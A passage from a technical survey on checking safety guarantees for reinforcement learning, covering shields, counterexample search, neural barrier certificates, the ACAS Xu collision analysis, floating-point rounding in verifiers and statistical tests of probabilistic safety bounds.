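| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
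| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The crossroads results repeat the three-state counterexample by Miller and colleagues on a longer path. A 75-step lookahead does not reach the end of the dangerous road, so the shield lets the agent enter, and the agent then cannot turn back. Increasing the lookahead from 6 to 75 steps makes no difference, so a designer who stopped testing there might conclude that lookahead is irrelevant. In the gravity environment, the risk falls gradually, but so does the reward.

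### A shield that relies on a critic

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model. The agent has a budget for its expected total cost. A neural network called the backup critic estimates, for each action, the lowest total cost the agent can still achieve after taking it. If the agent's proposed actions would exceed the budget, the shield shifts probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost.

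The guarantee then depends on the critic. If its estimates are off by at most Δ for every state and action, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma} ,$$

where x₀ is the initial budget. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. The cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10.

A one-state environment shows that small errors can accumulate like this. The agent can rest, which costs nothing, or work, which costs 0.1 per step. If it works once and then rests forever, the total cost is 0.1. Suppose the critic estimates this total as 0, so that Δ = 0.1, and the budget is also 0. The shield then allows the agent to work at every step, because the estimated cost is always 0. The discounted cost is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, half of what the bound permits.

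Nobody can measure Δ in a new environment, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, and the true minimum costs are unknown. The paper lists conditions under which Δ tends to zero, such as unlimited exploration of a finite environment, but these conditions do not limit the error at any particular moment, especially at the start of training, when the critic has learned almost nothing. The claim that the method guarantees safety during training therefore holds only if the critic is already accurate.

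Across six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, the agent stayed under the cost limit throughout in two and after the first few steps in two others. In the remaining two, where a robot navigates around hazards, its costs sometimes exceeded the limit. The agent still had fewer violations in those tasks than every competing method except one, which earned almost no reward.

### Can a proof about a model secure a real system?

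Some researchers want to secure advanced AI with proofs of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes verifying such systems relative to a world model, which describes how they affect their surroundings.

Andrew Dickson objected to such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He argued that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. In his view, strong guarantees about that world would require detailed models and precise measurements that are out of reach for the most serious threats. Replies defending the proposals said that the post misstated them. They said the proposals call for guarantees relative to an explicit model, which may be probabilistic and deliberately cautious, rather than certainty about the physical world.

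The results on shields support part of each position. Carr and colleagues show that an avoidance guarantee can hold even if the model is crude and its probabilities are entirely wrong, as long as it includes every possible transition. Dickson's demand for precision is too strong in that case. But no amount of data can show that the list of transitions is complete, so the designer has to justify it by other means, such as a fence that keeps a robot in its cell. It is hard to see what could justify such a list for an AI system that talks to people or designs molecules.

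Adding every conceivable transition to the model as a precaution can make shielding impossible. If the model allows the robot to slip at every step, whatever it does, the winning region is empty and no absolute shield exists. Even a cautious model must therefore leave out some conceivable transitions for the system to remain useful, and each omission needs a justification from outside the proof.

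## Searching trained policies and learned certificates for violations

Engineers who want to run a trained policy without a shield have to find out whether it breaks its specification. The policy is fixed after training, so runs differ only in their starting states and chance events. A program can search these possibilities for a run that violates the specification.

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) distinguishes falsifiers from verifiers. Both report only genuine violations, but a falsifier may miss some, while a verifier finds one whenever the policy is unsafe. A policy is therefore safe if a verifier finds nothing. Many practical tools are neither, because some of the violations they report are spurious.

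### What each kind of search can prove

| Method | What the program does | What a reported violation proves | What an empty search proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit exploration | Runs the policy from every possible start | The policy fails in the simulator | The policy is safe in the simulator, for the starts and steps covered |
| Probabilistic model checking | Computes the probability of a violation in a finite model | The model exceeds the limit | The model keeps to the limit |
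| Constraint solving | Looks for an input that satisfies equations describing a violation | This input breaks the property, if the solver is exact | No input breaks the property |
| Guided falsification | Simulates runs that seem likely to fail | The policy fails in the simulator | Nothing certain |

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used explicit exploration because the rules of Atari games are hidden inside an emulator, which leaves a constraint solver no equations to work with. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as "the bird avoids the cars" in Freeway, and tested six agents trained with leading methods of the time. The emulator varies the start of each game, so they ran every agent from every possible start and labelled each state it reached as safe or unsafe.

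All six agents violated 24 of the properties. Only four properties held for all six, and these are so easy that an agent acting at random satisfies them more than half the time. Some agents satisfied "don't die", which people find difficult, while many broke rules that take no planning, such as "don't walk out of bounds". Their training had rewarded only a high average score. A shield that looked a few steps ahead made every agent satisfy the rules that take no planning. The counts do not describe current agents, but each violation occurred in a real run in the emulator.

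A constraint solver searches for violations using equations, without running the policy. To check that a robot never chooses *forward* with an obstacle straight ahead, an engineer writes its neural network as equations, adds the conditions that an obstacle is straight ahead and that *forward* gets the highest score, and has the solver search for an input that satisfies all of them. Any such input is a violation. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

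Some solvers allow a small numerical error, δ. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that when such a solver reports no solution, that still proves none exists. But a solution it reports may satisfy the conditions only approximately, so it proves nothing until someone checks it exactly.

### Adding up runs until they exceed a limit

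If a specification limits a probability, one bad run is usually not enough to show that a policy violates it. Suppose a trained policy lands a drone on a platform next to a mast. At each step the drone lands with probability 0.6, drifts into the mast with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps hovering. The specification limits the probability of a collision to at most 0.12.

| Violating run | Probability | Total so far |
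|---|---|---|
| Collision at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hover once, then collide | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Hover twice, then collide | 0.3² × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.139 |
| Hover three times, then collide | 0.3³ × 0.1 = 0.0027 | 0.1417 |

The first two runs have a combined probability of 0.13, so they form a counterexample. Neither run is enough by itself. If the limit were 0.14, a counterexample would need all four runs.

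A model checker can compute the exact collision probability x without listing runs, by solving x = 0.1 + 0.3x, which gives x = 1/7, or about 0.143. The list is still useful because it shows an engineer how the collisions happen. If the specification requires a probability strictly below 1/7, the policy violates it, but no finite set of colliding runs can show this, because their total probability is always below 1/7.

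### Violations that exist only in the model

Most systems have too many states for a model checker, so a program first merges similar states. This can create spurious counterexamples.

Suppose a robot moves along squares 0 to 5, with a drop at square 5. Its policy moves it forward from squares 0, 1, 3 and 4 and stops it on square 2. The robot starts on square 0, so it goes to square 2 and stays there. A program then merges the squares into three pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5. The step from 1 to 2 connects the first pair to the middle one, and the step from 3 to 4 connects the middle pair to the last, which contains the drop. The model checker therefore reports a run that goes through all three pairs and ends at the drop.

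Replaying this run on the real system exposes the mistake, because the robot stops on square 2 and never reaches square 3. The program then splits the middle pair into separate squares and checks again. In the new model, nothing leads on from square 2, so no violation remains. This proves the policy safe, because merging states never removes a real transition. If the replay had ended in the drop, the search would have stopped with a genuine violation. Computer scientists call this cycle of merging, checking, replaying and splitting counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

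As with shields, the proof holds only if the model contains every real transition, and a model built from recorded runs may lack some. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model by grouping recorded states into a small graph, then checks it with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Because Storm may miss violations, a guided search then simulates runs from the states that look most dangerous, concentrating on situations that are rare in the recordings.

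They tested the method on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated insulin-dosing task. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. When they grouped the same data with a standard clustering method instead, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks, although the policies were the same. With a budget of 100 episodes, the guided search reported 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. After they added a shield, Storm found no violations, while the guided search still reported 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

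Some of these numbers include unconfirmed failures. The graph prescribed the same action as the policy in only 37% of its merged states in the insulin task, compared with 51% in Maze and 83% in Navigation2, so the policy may never follow a run that Storm finds in the graph. Confirming that the policy is unsafe would require replaying the run, although Le and colleagues write that after such a finding they can "conclude with certainty that the policy is unsafe". They also define a counterexample as a single path, which can refute a limit on a probability only if the probability of that path alone exceeds the limit.

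The counts from the guided search need the same caution. The published algorithm records a violation as soon as a learned estimate of future costs passes a threshold, whether or not the agent has hit anything. Before that, it may have altered the state to make it less familiar, without checking that the agent could reach the altered state. The same estimate triggers the shield, so the drop from 94 to 63 is not independent evidence that the shield works.

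Le and colleagues also state a theorem that the probability of missing a violation is at most δ. The theorem assumes most of what it is supposed to prove, namely that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a state that the graph marks as risky.

### Training a certificate against a solver

Instead of searching through runs, engineers can look for a certificate. Suppose the state x of a system changes over time according to $\dot x = f(x)$, with the controller already included in f. A Lyapunov function V for the rest point 0 has to satisfy

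$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and }\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0\ \text{ for every other } x .$$

These conditions force V to decrease along every run. (If they hold only near 0, the guarantee covers only runs that start close enough to 0.)

A barrier certificate h has three conditions. In the version by Ren and colleagues, h must be at least 0 at every initial state and below 0 at every unsafe state, and no run that starts where h ≥ 0 may ever leave that region. For a smooth function, it is enough for the third condition that

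$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)>0\quad\text{wherever } h(x)=0 ,$$

because h then rises at the edge of the region and pushes the system back inside.

Neural networks can represent complicated certificates, but a network that satisfies the conditions at a million sampled states may still violate them at states in between. Training therefore alternates between a learner, which proposes a certificate, and a solver, which looks for a state that violates a condition. The learner adds any violating state the solver finds to its data and tries again.

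A one-dimensional system shows how this works. Let $\dot x = x^3-x$, with initial states between −0.5 and 0.5 and unsafe states beyond ±2. The learner first proposes h(x) = 2.25 − x², which is positive at all initial states, negative at all unsafe ones, and zero at x = ±1.5. But at x = 1.5 the system moves outwards at a speed of 1.875, so h falls and the solver returns x = 1.5 as a counterexample. The learner then proposes h(x) = 0.64 − x², which is zero at x = ±0.8. There the system moves inwards at a speed of 0.288, so h rises and all the conditions hold.

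The first certificate failed even though the system was safe all along, so a failed certificate does not show that a controller is unsafe.

### A corner that sampling would miss

Many neural certificates use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Such a network is linear on each of many small regions and has kinks where the regions meet. The gradient does not exist at a kink, so the usual condition cannot be stated there.

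Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show with a small example that this matters. The system has two coordinates and a control input u of any size:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1+u,\qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1+5x_2 .$$

The system is safe as long as it stays within a distance of 3 from the origin. The proposed certificate is b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which describes a diamond with corners at a distance of 1 from the origin. At every point on the four straight edges, some choice of u keeps the system inside the diamond.

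At the top corner, however, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, no input keeps the system inside the diamond. Staying inside the right-hand edge requires u ≤ −5, while staying inside the left-hand edge requires u ≥ 5. The system therefore leaves the diamond, and then the safe region as well. Within a distance of 3, x₁ is at most 3, so x₂ grows at a rate of at least 5 − 3 = 2 whatever the controller does.

A test with randomly sampled states would almost certainly miss this, since the chance of hitting the exact corner is zero. *SEEV* (2024) later treated such points as a separate case, distinguishing counterexamples at a kink from those on a flat piece of the boundary and from unsafe states inside the supposedly safe region.

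### Learned certificates that failed an exact check

Zhang and colleagues checked four trained certificates and found that two included unsafe states. They had stopped training those two early, after three and five passes through the data. The two fully trained certificates passed. This confirms that the checker works, but it is unsurprising that certificates fail when their training is cut short.

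Ren and colleagues later proved a more informative result for systems whose controller is already fixed. No run leaves the region h ≥ 0 if and only if the system does not move outwards on any flat piece of the region's boundary, including the piece's edges. A program can therefore check each piece for a point where h falls, and a single such point refutes the certificate.

| System | Dimensions | Certificates checked | Certificates refuted |
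|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Seven of the 24 certificates failed, and the program proved the other 17 correct. Larger networks were no safer, and the two failures on Arch3 were the largest network with one hidden layer and the largest with two. The time needed grew quickly with the number of dimensions, from 4 seconds for the smallest network on Arch3 to more than eight hours for one on Decay. The 2023 method confirmed only five certificates, all on Arch3, and was inconclusive or ran out of memory on the rest.

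A solver can also reject a good certificate because the controller paired with it is faulty. Zhang and colleagues trained a certificate for a drone that has to avoid a tree, and a solver rejected it at one state close to the boundary. The solver checked the certificate under a particular steering rule, which made b fall at a rate of 1.30, whereas b would have risen slightly at that state without any steering. The steering rule was at fault, and the certificate was still useful for correcting it. A report of a violation should therefore state whether it concerns the controller, the certificate or the two together.

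### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on verifying neural networks has used the same aircraft policy, ACAS Xu, as a test case. ACAS Xu is an unmanned-aircraft version of a system that warns of mid-air collisions. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as an MDP and computed the best advice for every situation, which produced a very large table. A later proposal replaced an early version of the table with 45 small neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space.

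Once a second, one of the networks receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading and both speeds. It then gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used.

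Most earlier studies had verified single decisions. One well-known property is that the network orders a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property does not cover how the aircraft then moves or what the networks advise in the following seconds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop, in which the networks steer the aircraft and the new position becomes their next input.

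They made the task easy for the networks. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory at once and exactly. A collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. The search runs backwards from there:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings, which gave 1,267,200 cells.
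2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to the grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.
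5. If the chain gets that far, choose a starting point from it and simulate the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, halve one of the step sizes and search again.

The last step is needed because rounding changes the networks' inputs, so a collision in the rounded system may be spurious. In this case, the search found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks produced it too.

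In one especially troubling collision, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the aircraft with the warning system flies at only 114. The slower aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's way. By calculation from the starting values that Bak and Tran report, the two would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if it had flown straight. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network commands a right turn and keeps the aircraft turning for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, until the two are 254 feet apart.

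Other collisions had different causes. In one, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. In another encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

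They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. With the network's own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no collision. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it found a collision at 964 feet per second, in which the aircraft ended up 498.5 feet apart, just inside the limit.

The safety proof for fast aircraft has two gaps. It covers only the system with rounded inputs, so the original networks could still behave differently between grid points. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Neither gap affects the collisions, which Bak and Tran confirmed with the original networks.

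Ordinary simulation would have found some of the failures but not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes, so most of the latter contained none. In every simulated collision at equal altitude, the aircraft flew at 452 feet per second or less and the intruder at 928 or more. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two aircraft, but the figures are clear.) The backward search found collisions with the aircraft flying at 882 and with the intruder flying at only 390.

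The collisions show that these networks do not always keep two aircraft apart, even under ideal conditions. The networks could still reduce the number of collisions overall. Engineers usually evaluate such systems by simulating many encounters with and without the warnings and comparing the total collisions. A system can do well in this comparison and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The search used only the networks, so it is unclear whether the original table would give the same bad advice.

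### A proof about real numbers and a program that rounds

Constraint solvers usually treat a neural network as a function of real numbers. The computer that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common double-precision format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so the computer has to round 2⁵³ + 1, normally to 2⁵³. The order of an addition then affects the result:

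$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1 .$$

With real numbers, both results are 1. Suppose a car brakes whenever this sum is positive. A proof with real numbers shows that the car always brakes, but a computer that adds from left to right in the first order gets 0, so the car does not brake.

Careful verifiers allow for rounding by computing an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true result. In the first order, 2⁵³ + 1 lies between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so the final interval runs from 0 to 2 and includes both possible results. In the second order, every step is exact and the interval contains only 1. A verifier that uses the second order certifies that the car always brakes, and its proof is correct for real numbers but wrong for a car whose computer uses the first order.

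In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs are correct for the network computed with exact real numbers, and practically sound if they are correct for the program that actually runs. They prove that interval methods are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the program. If the order differs, for some sums the program's result lies outside the verified interval. The same order is hard to guarantee on graphics processors, which split a sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

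Switching the verifier to exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still prove something about a different function from the one the deployed network computes. The network's output also depends on the precision of the number format. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, added from left to right, is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so a network can pass a check on a workstation and behave differently on a smaller chip that uses lower precision.

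Szász and colleagues also built networks to mislead verifiers, and none of the eight verifiers they tested was practically sound on all of them. The test used a network that recognises handwritten digits, not a control policy, and it does not show how often rounding causes errors in ordinary networks. Trained networks probably seldom add numbers as different in size as 2⁵³ and 1. A property is also safe if it holds by a margin larger than any possible rounding error. The result is most worrying for properties that barely hold and for networks from untrusted sources.

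Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error. Bak and Tran's search avoids part of the problem by running the networks instead of reasoning about their equations, but this helps only if the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs as the one used for the search.

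### Repairing a policy with its own failures

Engineers can also use violations to repair a policy. In Boetius and Leue's scheme, a counterexample is an initial state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. A program searches for counterexamples and changes the policy so that it stays safe when started from any of them, while earning as much reward as possible. It then searches again, adds any new counterexamples to the list and repeats the process. The old ones stay on the list because a later change could bring back an earlier failure.

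The process may never end, even when a verifier does the searching. If it does end with a verifier, the final policy is safe. With a falsifier, it ends when the search finds no more violations, which does not prove that the policy is safe.

Suppose a car starts somewhere between 0 and 1 on a road towards a wall. It must brake immediately from any start at 0.5 or beyond, but its policy brakes only from 0.6 on. The verifier returns the midpoint of the failing starts, 0.55, as a counterexample, and the repair lowers the braking point to exactly 0.55. The next counterexamples are 0.525, 0.5125 and so on. After ten rounds the braking point is about 0.5001, and some starts still fail. If each repair instead sets the braking point 0.01 below the counterexample, it moves to 0.54, 0.51 and 0.495, and no failing starts remain after three rounds. The car now brakes unnecessarily from starts between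 0.495 and 0.5. A real policy can lose much more performance, as the CartPole policies of König and colleagues did when retraining made them safe for longer.

For reinforcement learning, the repair step takes a lot of computation because the program must simulate a whole run to see whether a small change to the policy helped. Boetius and Leue therefore propose a safety critic, a second network that predicts how close a run will come to an unsafe state. The program adjusts the policy until the critic rates every known counterexample as safe, and then checks the result by simulation.

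The critic can be wrong, so the program has to repair it too. In each round, it trains the critic to recognise the current failures and then adjusts the policy. After the first round, the critic may no longer recognise the original policy's failures, and the next adjustment can then restore that policy because the critic rates it as safe. Boetius and Leue suggest preventing this by keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They have not tested the method experimentally, and their definitions cover only deterministic environments.

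## Testing a probabilistic guarantee by experiment and checking a reported refutation

One violating run refutes the claim that a policy never fails. Many guarantees allow some failures, so a critic has to show that failures happen more often than the guarantee permits. This requires repeating the random process to which the guarantee's probability applies.

### What to repeat

As with the drone, a test has to repeat the random process that the guarantee's probability refers to. Depending on the guarantee, each repetition is a new data set with a new policy trained on it, a full training run with fresh random numbers, or an episode. One bad policy does not refute a guarantee over data sets or training runs.

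Many guarantees have the form "with probability 1 − δ over training, the policy fails in at most a fraction ε of its episodes." Testing such a guarantee takes many training runs and many episodes from each.

Pooling the two levels can produce a false refutation. Suppose one training run in twenty yields a policy that always crashes and the rest yield policies that never crash, so the overall crash rate is 5%. A tester who runs 20 episodes with each of three policies has a 14% chance of picking at least one bad policy and so seeing at least 20 crashes. If the 60 episodes were independent, the chance of so many crashes would be less than one in a billion.

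### Nine unsafe runs out of sixty

Suppose a method's developers claim that at most 5% of training runs yield an unsafe policy. A critic trains 60 policies and finds nine unsafe ones, where the claim leads one to expect three at most. If each run is unsafe with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the chance of nine or more is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{60-k}\ \approx\ 0.003 .$$

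It is lower still for any smaller probability. The critic can therefore reject the claim and say with 95% confidence that at least 8% of runs are unsafe.

| Unsafe runs out of 60 | Chance of at least this many at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 7.9% |
| 7 | 3.0% |
| 9 | 0.3% |

At the usual 5% significance level, the critic needs at least seven unsafe runs to reject the claim. A method with a true rate of 10%, twice what the developers claim, produces that many only 39% of the time, so passing this test is weak evidence for the claim.

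Critics also tend to try several environments and report the worst. If the true rate is exactly 5% in each of twenty environments, there is a 45% chance that at least one shows seven or more unsafe runs. Searching this way is legitimate because the theorem covers every environment, but the critic then has to repeat the test in the chosen environment with 60 new runs.

Suppose the 60 repetitions are episodes of one trained policy, and nine of them end in a violation. The same calculation shows that this policy fails in more than 5% of its episodes. That refutes a guarantee that every policy the method returns stays below 5%, but not the claim about training runs. The critic has seen only one unsafe run, and under that claim a run has up to a 5% chance of being unsafe. The 0.3% figure does not apply to that claim. If the critic trained twenty policies and picked the worst, the chance of finding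 at least one unsafe policy was as high as 64% under the claim.

### Average cost and the chance of a violation

A limit on expected cost needs a different test from a limit on the probability of a violation. The policy from the first section has a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the rest, so its expected cost exactly meets the limit of 1. In a test of 60 episodes, there is a 55% chance that every episode has zero cost. Otherwise, the average is at least 100/60 = 1.67, so a critic who simply compares the average with the limit will wrongly conclude 45% of the time that the policy exceeds the limit.

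A second policy has a cost of 300 in one episode out of a hundred. Its average cost is three times the limit, but it also has a 55% chance of showing no cost at all. If one episode can cost up to 300, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 33,700 episodes before an observed average of 3 is significant evidence that the policy exceeds the limit. Counting violations would not help either, because both policies have a violation in 1% of episodes but only one exceeds the cost limit.

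### Measured safety next to a proved bound

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) lists measured safety rates beside the bound from its theorem. While the agent is running, the shield learns how the system moves using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a normal distribution over next states instead of a single one. Before each action, the shield uses this model to predict what would happen if the agent took that action and a simple backup controller then took over. It draws an ellipsoid of likely states around each prediction. It allows the action if every ellipsoid is inside the safe set and the last one is inside a region where the backup controller can keep the system forever. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

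If the check at step $t$ is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, the probability of a violation during an episode is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. With 200 steps and $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ at each step, an episode is safe with probability at least 98%. The table gives results for six of the ten tasks, measured at the end of training and averaged over five runs. CPO and PPO-Lag are standard methods for constrained MDPs that use neither a model nor a backup controller.

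| Task | Proved bound | Shielded agent | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| CartPole with a target speed | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.884 |
| Second obstacle course | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.000 |
| Road with a speed limit | 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.000 |

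The shielded agent had no violations at this stage in any of the ten tasks. It had some early in training, when its model was still inaccurate. The theorem doesn't cover that period because it assumes a well-calibrated model. The theorem holds with probability 1 − δ, and five training runs are too few to estimate δ well. By the calculation used for the wet bridge, five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Supporting the bound of 0.98 for a single trained agent would take 149 episodes without a violation.

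A perfect score also does not show that the proof is right. The proof assumes that each ellipsoid contains the true state with probability at least 1 − $\epsilon_t$, but it sets the ellipsoid's size using a one-dimensional normal distribution. The default radius of 3.82 standard deviations leaves out about 0.01% of a normal distribution in one dimension, but 0.56% in CartPole's four dimensions. Over 200 steps these probabilities add up to more than 1, so the argument as written gives no bound for CartPole. A state outside the ellipsoid can still be safe, so a more careful argument might recover a useful bound.

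Goodall and Belardinelli did test another assumption, that the predicted states follow a normal distribution. They drew 5,000 samples per step from the learned model and checked their skewness and kurtosis, two measures of shape. On the second obstacle course and its two variants, every step from the 11th to the 20th failed the test. The deviations were small, and with so many samples even a harmless deviation can be statistically significant. But the guarantee depends on events with a probability of 0.0001, and 5,000 samples contain only 0.5 such events on average, so neither passing nor failing the test would show whether the assumption is accurate enough for the guarantee.

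In the Hopper task, the shield intervened at every step, so the perfect score is due to the backup controller, which kept the robot upright. The region where this controller is supposed to be safe forever came from simulation, with 256 runs for each candidate region. Even if all 256 runs are safe, the failure rate could be as high as 1.2%.

Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the violations of CPO and PPO-Lag to these methods limiting cost only in expectation, but that cannot explain the zeros in the table. The limit on expected cost was 0.01. If each unsafe step costs 1, as the listed settings suggest, the probability of any violation is at most the expected total cost, so a policy that met the limit would be safe in at least 99% of episodes. On the obstacle course, PPO-Lag failed to meet its limit even if costs were discounted, since with a discount factor of 0.99 a violation at the last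 of 200 steps would still count as 0.13. CPO came much closer to meeting the limit, and on CartPole with a target speed it earned an average reward of 152, compared with 30.7 for the shielded agent.

### A disputed promise of robustness

Korkmaz (2026) argues in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that safety-focused research on deep reinforcement learning "fails to deliver the guaranteed outcomes". The criticism concerns SA-MDP, RADIAL and ORP, three methods that train agents to withstand small disturbances of their input. These agents estimate a value for every action and choose the action with the highest value. The methods aim to certify that no disturbance up to size ε changes the chosen action.

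Korkmaz tested whether the estimated values of the other actions are still meaningful. In a random fraction of the states, the agent had to take either its second-ranked or its last-ranked action. If the ranking is right, taking the last action should lose more points than taking the second. The table gives the loss as a share of the largest possible loss, averaged over all fractions from 0 to 1.

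| Game | Forced action | Robust training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | ranked second | 0.449 | 0.191 |
| BankHeist | ranked last | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | ranked second | 0.414 | 0.247 |
| RoadRunner | ranked last | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | ranked second | 0.351 | 0.302 |
| Freeway | ranked last | 0.241 | 0.311 |

With robust training, the action ranked second did more damage in all three games than the one ranked last. The robust agents also estimated higher values than ordinary agents with similar scores.

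The averages measure the ranking imperfectly. An action's value describes the result of taking that action once and the best actions afterwards, whereas an agent that has to deviate in most states rarely takes its best action. But Korkmaz also reports a comparison in which the last-ranked action did less damage at every fraction, including small ones.

A small MDP shows how the training objective can cause this. In each of two states, the best action is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.11 and 0.10. SA-MDP adds a penalty to the usual learning error, and the penalty falls as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions grows. If the agent assigns the values 1.06, 0.103 and 0.106, it reverses the order of the two inferior actions. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the learning error is then 0.002 higher than with the true values but the penalty is 0.111 lower, so the objective favors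 the wrong values. Korkmaz proves that such cases exist, but the proof compares only these two sets of values and does not show where training would end.

The best action is the same in both sets of values, so the agent behaves identically. The difference between them matters to an engineer who wants to use the lower ranks, for example in a shield that replaces a blocked action with the agent's second choice. The experiment did not disturb the agents' input, so it could not test the certificates' guarantees.

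The developers of the three methods do not appear to have published a reply. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* makes a separate criticism, that agents trained to act consistently across similar states perform worse once an attack succeeds. This criticism does not invalidate the certificates either, because they cover only disturbances too small to succeed.

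### Checking a refutation

A reader can check a reported refutation by asking five questions in this order.

1. Does the environment meet every other assumption? Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem requires every episode to start in the region where the backup controller is safe. Their description of CartPole gives starting angles of up to 0.5 radians in either direction, but angles beyond 0.2095 are already unsafe. Anyone who rebuilt the task from this description would find 58% of episodes unsafe at the first step. This would not refute the theorem, because those starts violate its assumption. The range is probably a misprint, since the measured safety rate was 100%.

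2. Did the critic evaluate the policy exactly? In a small MDP, solving a few linear equations gives the exact probability of a violation, but estimates from episodes contain errors. Suppose the limit is 5% and every policy has a violation in exactly 4% of its episodes. A critic who runs 60 episodes per policy and calls it unsafe after four or more violations will misjudge 22% of the policies. Out of 60 training runs, about 13 would look unsafe, although all of them comply.

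3. Is the tested code the published algorithm? The caption of Goodall and Belardinelli's results gives a tolerance of 0.00001, but most of their bounds match the default of 0.0001. For 200 steps, the smaller tolerance promises 99.8% safe episodes and the larger one 98%. A true violation rate of 1% would break the first promise and keep the second. The same question arises when one counterexample is supposed to cover several methods. According to the formula in the *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, RADIAL stops penalising an action once the best action is far enough ahead. In the two-state MDP, the true values then incur no penalty unless the required lead is above 0.69, so the reversal does not occur there.

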